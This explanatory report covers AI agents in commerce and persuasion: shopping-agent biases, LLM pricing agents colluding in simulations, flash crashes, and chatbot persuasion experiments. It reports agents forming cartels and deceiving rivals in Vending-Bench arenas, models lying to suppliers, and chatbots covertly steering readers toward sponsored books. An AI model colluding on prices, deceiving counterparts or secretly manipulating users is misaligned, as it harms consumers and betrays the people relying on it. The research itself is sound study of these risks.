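Simple mistakes have declined fastest as models have improved. When Allouah and colleagues showed agents products that were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o failed to choose that one 72 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15 percent. The newest models they tested followed instructions about budget, colour and brand almost perfectly. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, GPT-3.5 sometimes paid more than the retail price. GPT-4.1 never did, but it still exceeded its budget in about 2 percent of cases, which is a lot for software that might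 make thousands of purchases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also resisted crude prompt injection much better than GPT-4o.

The tendency to take the first offer didn't fade in the same way, since GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the models that showed it most strongly. Position bias persisted too, and could reverse without warning, as when an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. The shopkeeper agents' tendency to please customers also persisted across several models. Anthropic suspects that it comes from training models to be helpful, in which case a more capable model would not necessarily bargain harder.

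Better models won't necessarily help a person whose agent is weaker than the other side's. If every agent improves by the same amount, that person could lose as much as before.

### The experiment that would settle it

The most important gap is the lack of comparisons with people. Qian and Zhu (2026) provide a comparison from a game in which 216 people, several AI models and a purpose-built statistical program bargained over coloured chips under identical conditions. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes the set-up. People and AI models gained about the same in total, but in different ways. The models made generous offers that other models usually accepted, while people proposed fairer trades and were refused more often. The statistical program gained the most by making aggressive offers, even though other players often rejected them. An agent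 that does well among generous agents might therefore do badly against a tough one.

In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people each played three bargaining games, one with an AI adviser, one with a coach that commented on their ideas, and one with an agent that acted for them. Researchers could therefore compare how the same person did with each kind of help. The order varied so that practice couldn't favour any one kind.

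A decisive experiment would do something similar with real purchases. It would recruit a few thousand members of the public who were about to spend their own money on, say, a used bike or a hotel. For each purchase, it would randomly assign them to shop for themselves, use a leading agent or use a cheap one. Some would write their agent's instructions and others would be interviewed instead, which would test the explanation for Project Deal's results. Sellers could use agents too, and they would keep their profits, which would give them a reason to tailor their listings to buyers' agents.

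The researchers would then calculate each person's net gain:

G = v − p − c · t − f

Here *v* is what the purchase is worth to her, *p* is the price, *t* is the number of hours she spent, *c* is what an hour is worth to her, and *f* is the agent's fee. The price and the hours are easy to record. To measure *v*, the researchers could have some people and their agents each choose an option, show those people both options without saying which was which, and let them keep the one they preferred. If people prefer a stronger agent's results 61 percent of the time, as 17 of the 28 did in Project Deal, a test with about 170 people would have a four in five chance of detecting that preference.

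The share of shoppers with agents should also vary between cities, so that the experiment can distinguish agents that create new gains from agents that win money from people without agents. The optimists would have strong evidence if even the cheap agent left its users better off than people who shopped for themselves, and if total gains for buyers and sellers rose with the number of agents. If only users of the leading agent were better off and total gains stayed the same, agents would mostly be moving money to the people who could afford the best ones.

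## Do markets run by agents stay competitive and stable?

A buyer's agent that compares every shop still can't find a bargain if all the shops charge too much. Economists worry that pricing software could keep prices above the competitive level without anyone telling it to, a problem they call algorithmic collusion. Another worry is that many agents could make the same mistake at the same time and cause a crash.

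### High prices without an agreement

Suppose two shops sell the same printer cartridge at a high price and split a profit of $100 each week. If one shop cuts its price slightly, it gets all the customers and earns $100 that week. The other shop responds by cutting its own price, and after that neither makes any profit.

Let δ (delta) be what a dollar of next week's profit is worth to a shop this week. If both shops keep the price high, each expects

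50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50 / (1 − δ)

A shop that undercuts earns 100 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the price high is therefore at least as profitable if 50 / (1 − δ) is at least 100, which means that δ is at least one half.

Almost every business meets that condition. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, δ for one week is about 0.999. The shops don't need to talk to each other, because it is enough for each to expect that a price cut will start a price war. This matters legally because competition law generally forbids firms from agreeing on a high price, but not from choosing one independently.

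High prices are harder to sustain with more sellers. Five equal shops would earn $20 each, but one that undercut the others would still get $100, so δ would have to be at least 0.8. Slow reactions also make high prices harder to sustain. With two shops, if one took ten weeks to respond to the other's price cut, the shop that cut its price would earn $100 in each of those weeks, and δ would have to be at least 0.93. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes removes most of that delay.

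But this shows only that high prices can last once both shops charge them. Two shops that always charge low prices would also have no reason to change. Cartel members raise prices by talking to each other, and economists weren't sure that software could do it without communicating.

### Programs that learned by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in 2020 that pricing programs can learn to collude, at least in a simulation. The programs used Q-learning, a simple method that tracks how profitable each price has been in each situation, usually picks the best one and sometimes tries another at random. They couldn't communicate and weren't told to cooperate, but they learned to charge more than competing sellers would. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices rose again over several rounds.

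The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Where two stations were each other's only local competitors, margins rose when both adopted the software, by about 28 percent in an early version of the study, but didn't change when only one did. Margins didn't rise like this at stations with no local competitor. Better pricing should have raised margins there too, so the software probably raised them elsewhere by weakening competition.

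### Language models and a few words of instruction

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and neither knew that its competitor was software.

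With a cost of $1 per item, competing sellers would charge $1.47 and a monopolist $1.92. GPT-4 charged more than $1.47 under both versions of its instructions, which differed by only a few lines. One version mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and prices averaged $1.69, or 15 percent above the competitive level. The other repeated that the agent should protect its profits, and prices were higher still, with profits close to a monopolist's. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the second version, they also answered that lower prices increase sales, so the reminder in the first version added no new information.

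Fish and colleagues then tested whether trying to avoid a price war was part of the cause. They rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it continue. The agent charged substantially more than it had in the original run.

When agents with different instructions competed, the agent reminded about undercutting charged less and earned more. A firm could therefore gain by giving its agent more aggressive instructions. But if both firms did so, customers would still pay about 15 percent too much.

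In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions about protecting profits. Prices averaged $1.79, 22 percent above the competitive level.

### What happens when sellers differ

In most of these experiments, two identical agents faced each other. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made some patient and others short-sighted by telling each one how far ahead to maximise profits.

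| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of this fits the cartridge example. A short-sighted seller has a low δ, and a seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't tell when to retaliate. The result for three sellers doesn't fit, since the theory predicts a third seller will make high prices harder to sustain. The difference in model size didn't help customers either, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

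### Agents that can email each other

Agents in a real market might also be able to talk to each other. Andon Labs, the company behind the San Francisco shop, tests this in a simulation. In the basic version, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and tries to make as much money as possible. In the arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

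Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in a vending machine simulation, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. In a later test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to an account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14 itself. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to Сизов (2026). When Opus matched the new price, which saved customers one cent a bottle, Sol complained to the simulation's management and demanded a fine.

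Models differ a lot in how often they collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. In one arena run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization".

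Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the three newest models tested colluded, and that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. All three still lied to suppliers, so they hadn't simply become more honest.

An agent can refuse to join a cartel and still keep its price high because it expects a price cut to start a price war. GPT-5.2 is the newest model in the experiments where agents can't message each other, so these experiments don't show whether models like Opus 5.5 also avoid this silent kind of collusion. Silent collusion may be hard to detect from an agent's reasoning. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment in which even the model with the most faithful reasoning charged more than the competitive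 price.

### How much of the sceptics' case survives

Language models arrive already trained and reached high prices within 300 rounds, so one objection to Calvano's result doesn't apply to them. Sceptics doubted that the result mattered in practice, because Q-learning needs hundreds of thousands of rounds. A shop that changed its prices once an hour would need 57 years for 500,000 rounds. It would also lose money while the program learned, and competitors could exploit the program's habits.

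The objection that the simulated markets are unrealistic still applies. Fish and colleagues got similar results when demand varied randomly and when one seller had a better product, but they accept that their market leaves out many real-world complications. For example, costs never changed and no new competitor could enter.

New competitors could make a big difference, since a price 22 percent above the competitive level gives them a good reason to enter. If Keppo and colleagues' results carry over, adding one rival to a two-seller market wouldn't help customers, but adding three would. It is plausible that three would enter a market for phone covers sold online, but much less so that three airlines would start flying between two small cities.

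Optimists also expect buyers' agents to shop around and abandon expensive sellers. This would make undercutting more profitable, but it would also make the price war that follows more costly. Suppose many buyers are inattentive, so a shop that undercuts earns only $70, and each shop still makes $20 a week during a price war. Keeping the price high then pays if δ is at least 0.4, compared with 0.5 when all buyers switch at once. Attentive buyers therefore make high prices harder to sustain, but a shop that reviews its prices every week has a δ well above both thresholds.

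Buyers' agents might help more by negotiating secret discounts, because a rival can't retaliate against a price cut it doesn't see. They would help less if they took the first offer, as most agents did in Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share indexes were already down about 4 percent when they fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account of the causes that September.

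A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought the first contracts and soon tried to sell them, largely to each other. In one 14-second period, the firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

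All this reselling counted as trading, so the fund's program sold faster. For example, if 10,000 contracts were traded in one minute, the program would aim to sell 900 in the next. If reselling then doubled the total to 20,000, it would aim to sell 1,800, even though nobody new wanted to buy.

Many firms' systems stopped trading when they detected unusual prices, which left very few buyers. Some shares sold for a cent. The futures price stopped falling after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. The fund had made a similar sale before, over more than five hours, partly by hand and with programs that took account of price. This time it took about 20 minutes. (Prosecutors later charged a London trader whose fake orders, they said, had contributed to the crash, so the fund's program may not be the whole explanation.)

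Pricing programs that react to each other can also drive up the price of ordinary goods. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were pricing a book about flies by multiplying each other's price, one by 0.998 and the other by 1.27. Each round raised both prices by about 27 percent until one passed $23 million, though no customer had to pay it.

### Many agents on a few models

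The firms in the flash crash had written their own programs, but thousands of firms may run their AI agents on the same few models. Hammond and colleagues warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that similar agents could fail in the same way at the same time.

Suppose 10,000 trading agents each have a 1 percent chance of believing a false news story and selling their shares. If their mistakes are independent, about 100 of them sell, and other traders barely notice. If they all have the same flaw, there is a 99 percent chance that none of them sells and a 1 percent chance that all 10,000 do. A firm that tested only its own agent would find a 1 percent error rate in both cases. Real agents would fall in between, because firms give them different instructions and information.

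Agents that run on the same model can share a bias, and an update to the model can change that bias for all of them at once. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, Gemini 2.5 Flash's position bias changed with an update. If thousands of shoppers had been using that model, the sellers it used to favour could have lost many of their sales on the day of the update.

But the idea that shared biases could crash a real market still rests on analogy. The flash crash happened in a real market but involved much simpler programs, and the evidence of shared biases in AI agents comes from simulations. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found few studies of AI agents trading together in a live market.

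The analogy works best for things that people resell, such as shares and cryptocurrency, because a falling price can make other owners sell too. It works badly for hotel rooms, since a traveller doesn't usually sell her booking because the price has dropped. If her agent shares a flaw with thousands of others, they are more likely to all want the same hotel.

Sealing off agent markets would limit who loses money in a crash, but the agents would still make similar mistakes. Using a wider range of models could make their mistakes less alike. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that it might also keep prices down, provided the models work in really different ways and aren't just different sizes of the same model.

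### What authorities and courts have done

Competition law can deal with people who use software to carry out an agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with other sellers and writing code to apply the agreed prices.

The largest recent dispute is about software shared by competing landlords, a RealPage program that recommends rents. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, arguing that landlords were giving it private information that helped it recommend rents to their competitors. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, and could train its models on private data only if it was at least a year old. Keppo and colleagues' experiment supports the theory behind the case, since prices fell when one seller had less data than the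 other.

Renters also sued, and a federal court has approved their settlement, according to Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* describes a smaller settlement between one landlord and nine states. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states still wants to pursue its case despite the federal settlement. The District of Columbia's lawsuit also continues, but a judge has cancelled its March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

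Settlements leave the limits of the law unclear, but a US appeals court ruled in 2025 that Las Vegas hotels hadn't broken competition law merely by each buying the same pricing software. Since January 2026, California law has banned coercing another business into adopting prices that a shared algorithm recommends.

None of this clearly covers two shops whose agents share no data and avoid a price war on their own, perhaps without their owners' knowledge. In an experiment by Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 agents charged collusive prices, but when the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no. They quote Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

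A company could run its pricing agent against a copy of that agent before letting it set real prices. It could also tell the agent not to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions.

### Evidence from real prices

Generative AI already helps set some real prices. Keppo and colleagues mention that Delta Air Lines uses it for some of its domestic fares, and Fish and colleagues mention Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu. Fish and colleagues also cite research showing that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But markups can grow because software predicts demand better, even if competition hasn't weakened.

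To tell whether AI agents weaken competition, researchers would need to know each seller's prices and costs, which system set the prices, and when the seller started using it. If agents do weaken competition, margins should rise most when the last seller in a local market adopts one, as they did at German petrol stations.

A marketplace could also test for collusion by paying for a week-long discount at randomly chosen sellers. Rivals that compete normally might lower their prices a little to keep some customers. If the rivals' agents instead made deep cuts that cost the rivals money that week, then raised prices again once the discount ended, they would be punishing the discount in the way that sustains collusion.

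To test for shared mistakes, researchers would need a record of which model placed each order. They could then check whether orders from unrelated firms shifted in the same direction within hours of a model update. Marketplaces and exchanges have the order records, and AI companies know when they updated their models, so they would have to combine their data.

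## How far can AI conversation change what people believe and buy?

A competitive market doesn't protect a shopper whose assistant talks her into the wrong product. How far companies can steer their users, and campaigns can win votes, through an AI system depends on how much a conversation with it can change what people believe and buy. Researchers have run many experiments on this since 2024, most about politics and a few about shopping.

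### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can win people over to a higher minimum wage. They ask a few thousand people how much they agree with the idea, on a scale from 0 to 100. They pick half of them at random to talk with a chatbot that has instructions to argue for it, while the other half chat about something harmless. Then everyone answers again. The persuasion effect is

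E = average answer after the persuasive chat − average answer after the harmless chat

If the averages are 58 and 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. The second group is needed because people's answers drift when they are asked the same question twice. Random assignment means the groups otherwise differ only by chance.

An average shift of 8 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. Some researchers instead report how many more people ended up on the chatbot's side, which can give a much bigger number for the same conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had a chatbot argue with people about universal basic income. One conversation moved the average answer by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 percent of the scale's length. On a proposal to pay everyone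 $1,500 a month, it moved 21 percent of people to the chatbot's side.

In 2024, the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 discuss conspiracy theories with people who believed them. The conversations weakened those beliefs for at least two months. Many researchers had doubted that facts could weaken such beliefs.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to persuade each person of a position the researchers had chosen. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it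 had written.

They also measured what each change to the chatbot added:

| Change | Extra effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
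| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone without much money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot, and the safeguards on commercial models wouldn't apply to it.

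Telling models to use facts made them more persuasive than seven other strategies did, including telling stories and appealing to the user's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But claims were also less accurate when models were told to use facts. For the newer GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model told to make things up made more false claims without changing more minds. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by 15.9 points, and nearly 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate.

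Information about the user helped surprisingly little. Some models knew the person's age, politics and reasons for their view, but no method of personalization added more than a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Tailoring an argument helps only if different people respond to different arguments, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that researchers dispute how much they do. (Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for interactive messages. On that point the much larger British sample is better evidence.)

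A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original shift.

### Voters in three countries

People may hold opinions of candidates more firmly than opinions of policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

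In the United States, a chat of about six minutes with a pro-Kamala Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters nearly four points toward her on a 100-point scale (Petrova 2025, *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*). Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved less. The larger shift is less than half the average effect in the British experiments, but more than a video advertisement typically achieves. People who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved more than people who already leaned toward that candidate. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

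Facts mattered here too. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both studies, points out that the chatbots became much less persuasive when Lin and colleagues stopped them from making factual claims. Vargiu and Nai (2025) observe in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots also got more facts wrong when they argued for right-wing positions.

### AI against people who are paid to persuade

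These effects would matter less if any competent person could achieve them. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten questions. Each had a partner, either a person or Claude, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Human partners earned money when the quiz taker followed their advice.

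Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 67.5 percent of the time and a human's advice 59.9 percent of the time. People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent of the questions right. Accuracy was 82 percent when Claude argued for the right answer and 55 percent when it argued for the wrong one.

Claude's advantage was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each question after that. Quiz takers who saw through a wrong answer from Claude trusted it less on later questions, but seeing through a human had no such effect. This gives some support to the idea that users will abandon a disloyal agent, but the quiz takers sometimes already knew the right answer, while a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel usually doesn't know which one is quietest.

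In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 did no better overall than the human partners. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that the results of comparisons between AI and people vary widely, largely because of the setting.

Newer models have beaten much stronger opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to prepare. AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

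Speed seems to explain most of this. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI models wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI models to the debaters' length and pace, the models did only as well as debaters who had practised against them. So AI may have little advantage in text messages, where few people will read 300 words at a time.

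### Opinions and actions

Most of these experiments asked only what people thought, and changing someone's answer on a survey is easier than getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

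The chatbots that changed the most opinions did not get the most signatures. Telling chatbots to use facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among people who didn't. This suggests that sellers may need quite different methods to get an interested shopper to buy today than to change her mind about a product.

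AI can also persuade people to give to charity. In the contest with canvassers, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence, although their firm had collected for the charity for years. When the researchers offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier conversations, whether with AI or a canvasser, no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

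The opinion changes in that project also faded. Among people who answered again after five to ten months, the effect of talking to AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of talking to a human fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Selling books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether a chatbot can persuade people on a seller's behalf. They asked 2,012 regular readers of ebooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw to be "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

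| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

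(The last column is an average score. People who noticed no bias scored zero, and the others scored the share of the books they named that really were sponsored.)

Instructing the chatbot to sell made a big difference, which was about the same for all five models. Putting sponsored books first had little effect, as did replacing the search page with a chatbot that had no instructions to sell.

The models praised sponsored books and described them at greater length. They described the other books flatly or added warnings about them, and playing down these books was more strongly correlated with sales than praising the sponsored ones. Sales were also higher when the models matched a book to what the reader had said. Personalization may therefore matter more in shopping than in politics, because people's tastes in books differ more than their reasons for supporting a policy. The researchers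 didn't vary these tactics at random, so the correlations could partly reflect which readers were easier to persuade.

Only 22 percent of the people who used the openly persuasive chatbot thought it was biased. Those who noticed the bias could usually name the book it had promoted.

### What the labels did

The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower among those who saw a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label, a difference that could be due to chance. A calculation from the published margins of error suggests that the true effect is between a 12-point reduction and a 1-point increase. The people who saw the label and warning took part about two weeks after those who didn't, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a single experiment would give. Even a 12-point reduction would have left the chatbot very persuasive.

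Other experiments also suggest that labels offer little protection. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), about half of the participants who could have seen a "sponsored" icon didn't notice it. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) tested AI-written product descriptions on 529 people. Simply stating that a product was sustainable had no effect on what people chose. Describing the good it would do, or mentioning that other people chose it, roughly doubled the odds that they would pick it, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 67 percent. Shoppers might welcome a nudge toward sustainable products, but sellers could use the same wording to promote any product.

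The chatbot that hid its sales pitch sold far fewer sponsored books than the one that pitched openly, because hiding the pitch ruled out some of its most effective tactics. It still beat neutral descriptions by about 14 points.

### How much did the readers lose?

Before the researchers revealed the purpose of the experiment, they offered each person a dollar in place of the book. Around a third kept their book, and people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After learning which books were sponsored, about another 5 percent of the people in the persuasion groups gave theirs up. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had genuinely convinced people.

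A less dramatic explanation is that people had little reason to prefer one book over another. Sponsorship was random, so a sponsored book suited the reader about as well as the others on the screen. Most people also preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so they can't have cared much which one they got. A chatbot can apparently determine which of several similar things someone chooses when little is at stake, but the experiment doesn't show that it could sell a traveler a worse hotel for $400 more.

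But many everyday purchases are like the books. A seller of phone covers would pay a lot to win most of the customers who don't mind which one they buy.

### Why laboratory effects are not population effects

All these participants had a conversation because researchers paid them to. Outside the laboratory, the effect on a whole population also depends on how many people have the conversation and on how much of the change lasts:

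population effect = r · E · k

Here *r* is the share of people who have the conversation, *E* is the persuasion effect, and *k* is the share of that effect that remains when people make their decision. If 5 percent of voters have a conversation that moves them 3 points, the average voter moves 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 points. If only a third of the effect lasts until election day, the average shift falls to 0.05 points.

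In an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, 21 percent of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. If all of them had a conversation that moved them 3 points in the same direction, and a third of the effect lasted, the average adult would move by 0.21 points. This estimate is generous, because looking up a candidate differs from talking to a chatbot instructed to win votes. The people a campaign most wants to reach may also be the least likely to ask a chatbot. According to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), only 9 percent of undecided voters expected to use one for this, compared with 15 percent of people voting for Democrats and 17 percent of those voting for Republicans.

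A campaign can instead pay to start conversations, though Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found this difficult in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In their survey experiment, a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained after five weeks. A video of a teacher making the same case was equally persuasive. The chatbot's effect was the same whether it said it was an AI or claimed to be human.

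The researchers then advertised the chatbot on Meta's platforms. They spent $199.74 on advertising and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including computing. If each conversation has a 5 percent chance of winning a lasting supporter, a supporter costs $74. Recruiting people through a survey company would lower that to $48. They estimate that winning a supporter with video advertisements costs $100.

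That comparison rests on assumptions that favour AI. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's laboratory effect would survive in the real world and used the lowest answer, 1 percent, but they assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. At the experts' median answer of 14 percent, winning a supporter by video would cost only about $7.

The bigger obstacle was finding people who wanted to talk. When Chen and colleagues offered a dollar for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would win about 57,000 votes.

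### Eight weeks of quiet argument

People already talk to popular AI assistants, so a company that runs one doesn't need to advertise to start conversations. Velez and colleagues tested how much such a company could secretly influence its users. They built an assistant and gave it to 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, the assistant began to argue against some randomly chosen users' views on universal basic income, but only when the subject came up naturally. These users had more than 92,000 conversations over the next eight weeks.

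Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much people's answers differ. In another group, a single open argument at the end of the experiment moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. On the proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the first effect was 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance, and the second was 21 points.

The assistant rarely had an opportunity to bring up a basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the users it was meant to persuade had seen it mention the idea. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics to discuss, but 40 percent of the users still never saw a mention.

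Low exposure is only part of the explanation, because a passing remark is also much weaker than an argument. If the entire effect came from the 60 percent who saw a mention, it was about 0.057 standard deviations for each of them, a sixth of what one open argument achieved.

The timing also favored the open argument, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes. If 40 percent of that effect lasted for a month, as in the British experiments, it would shrink to about 0.14 standard deviations, which is still four times the effect of the secret campaign.

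Velez and colleagues infer that a company would have to argue openly to change many minds, which regulators could police more easily and users might resent. Their experiment supports this for a subject that people rarely bring up. Shopping is different because users start the conversation themselves, for example by asking an assistant for a hotel, while a political campaign would have to pay to start one.

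Suppose people make 5 percent of their purchases through an assistant that secretly promotes sponsored products, and it shifts their choices toward those products by 14 percentage points, as the secretive bookseller did. Sponsored products would then gain 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 percentage points of the whole market, nearly five times the shift in the voting example. The effect wouldn't need to last, because the sale is complete as soon as the user pays.

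### Ordinary campaigning, or a cheap method that is spreading

A modest interpretation is that AI is one more way to campaign. Chen and colleagues found it about as persuasive as a good video, and Velez and colleagues compare their secret assistant's effect to that of campaign advertisements. Rival campaigns will use chatbots too, partly canceling out each other's efforts. People may also stop listening, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* finds that a chatbot is less persuasive when users think it is biased.

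Others see AI persuasion as cheap and growing in reach. A conversation cost Chen and colleagues about five cents in computing, while the canvassers who competed with AI earned £140 an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. They add that if both sides in a contest have equally good AI, the companies that supply it gain power that rival campaigns wouldn't cancel out, because those companies can decide which positions their models will argue for.

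For politics, the evidence so far better supports the view that AI conversation has modest effects. The large effects come from studies of paid participants and mostly fade, and the one long test in everyday use found very little effect. The case for concern is stronger in shopping, where the user asks for advice and the seller needs to influence only one decision. But that case rests mainly on people choosing a single ebook with a chatbot that was instructed to sell. OpenAI says it keeps advertising out of ChatGPT's answers, so the results show what an assistant could do more than what the leading ones are known to do.

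### What field evidence would decide

A campaign could text a random sample of voters an offer to chat with an AI, send others a fixed message, and leave the rest alone. Researchers would survey all three groups months later and include everyone the campaign had contacted, whether or not they replied. Counting only those who replied would repeat the problem with laboratory studies, because people who agree to a political chat with an AI are unusual.

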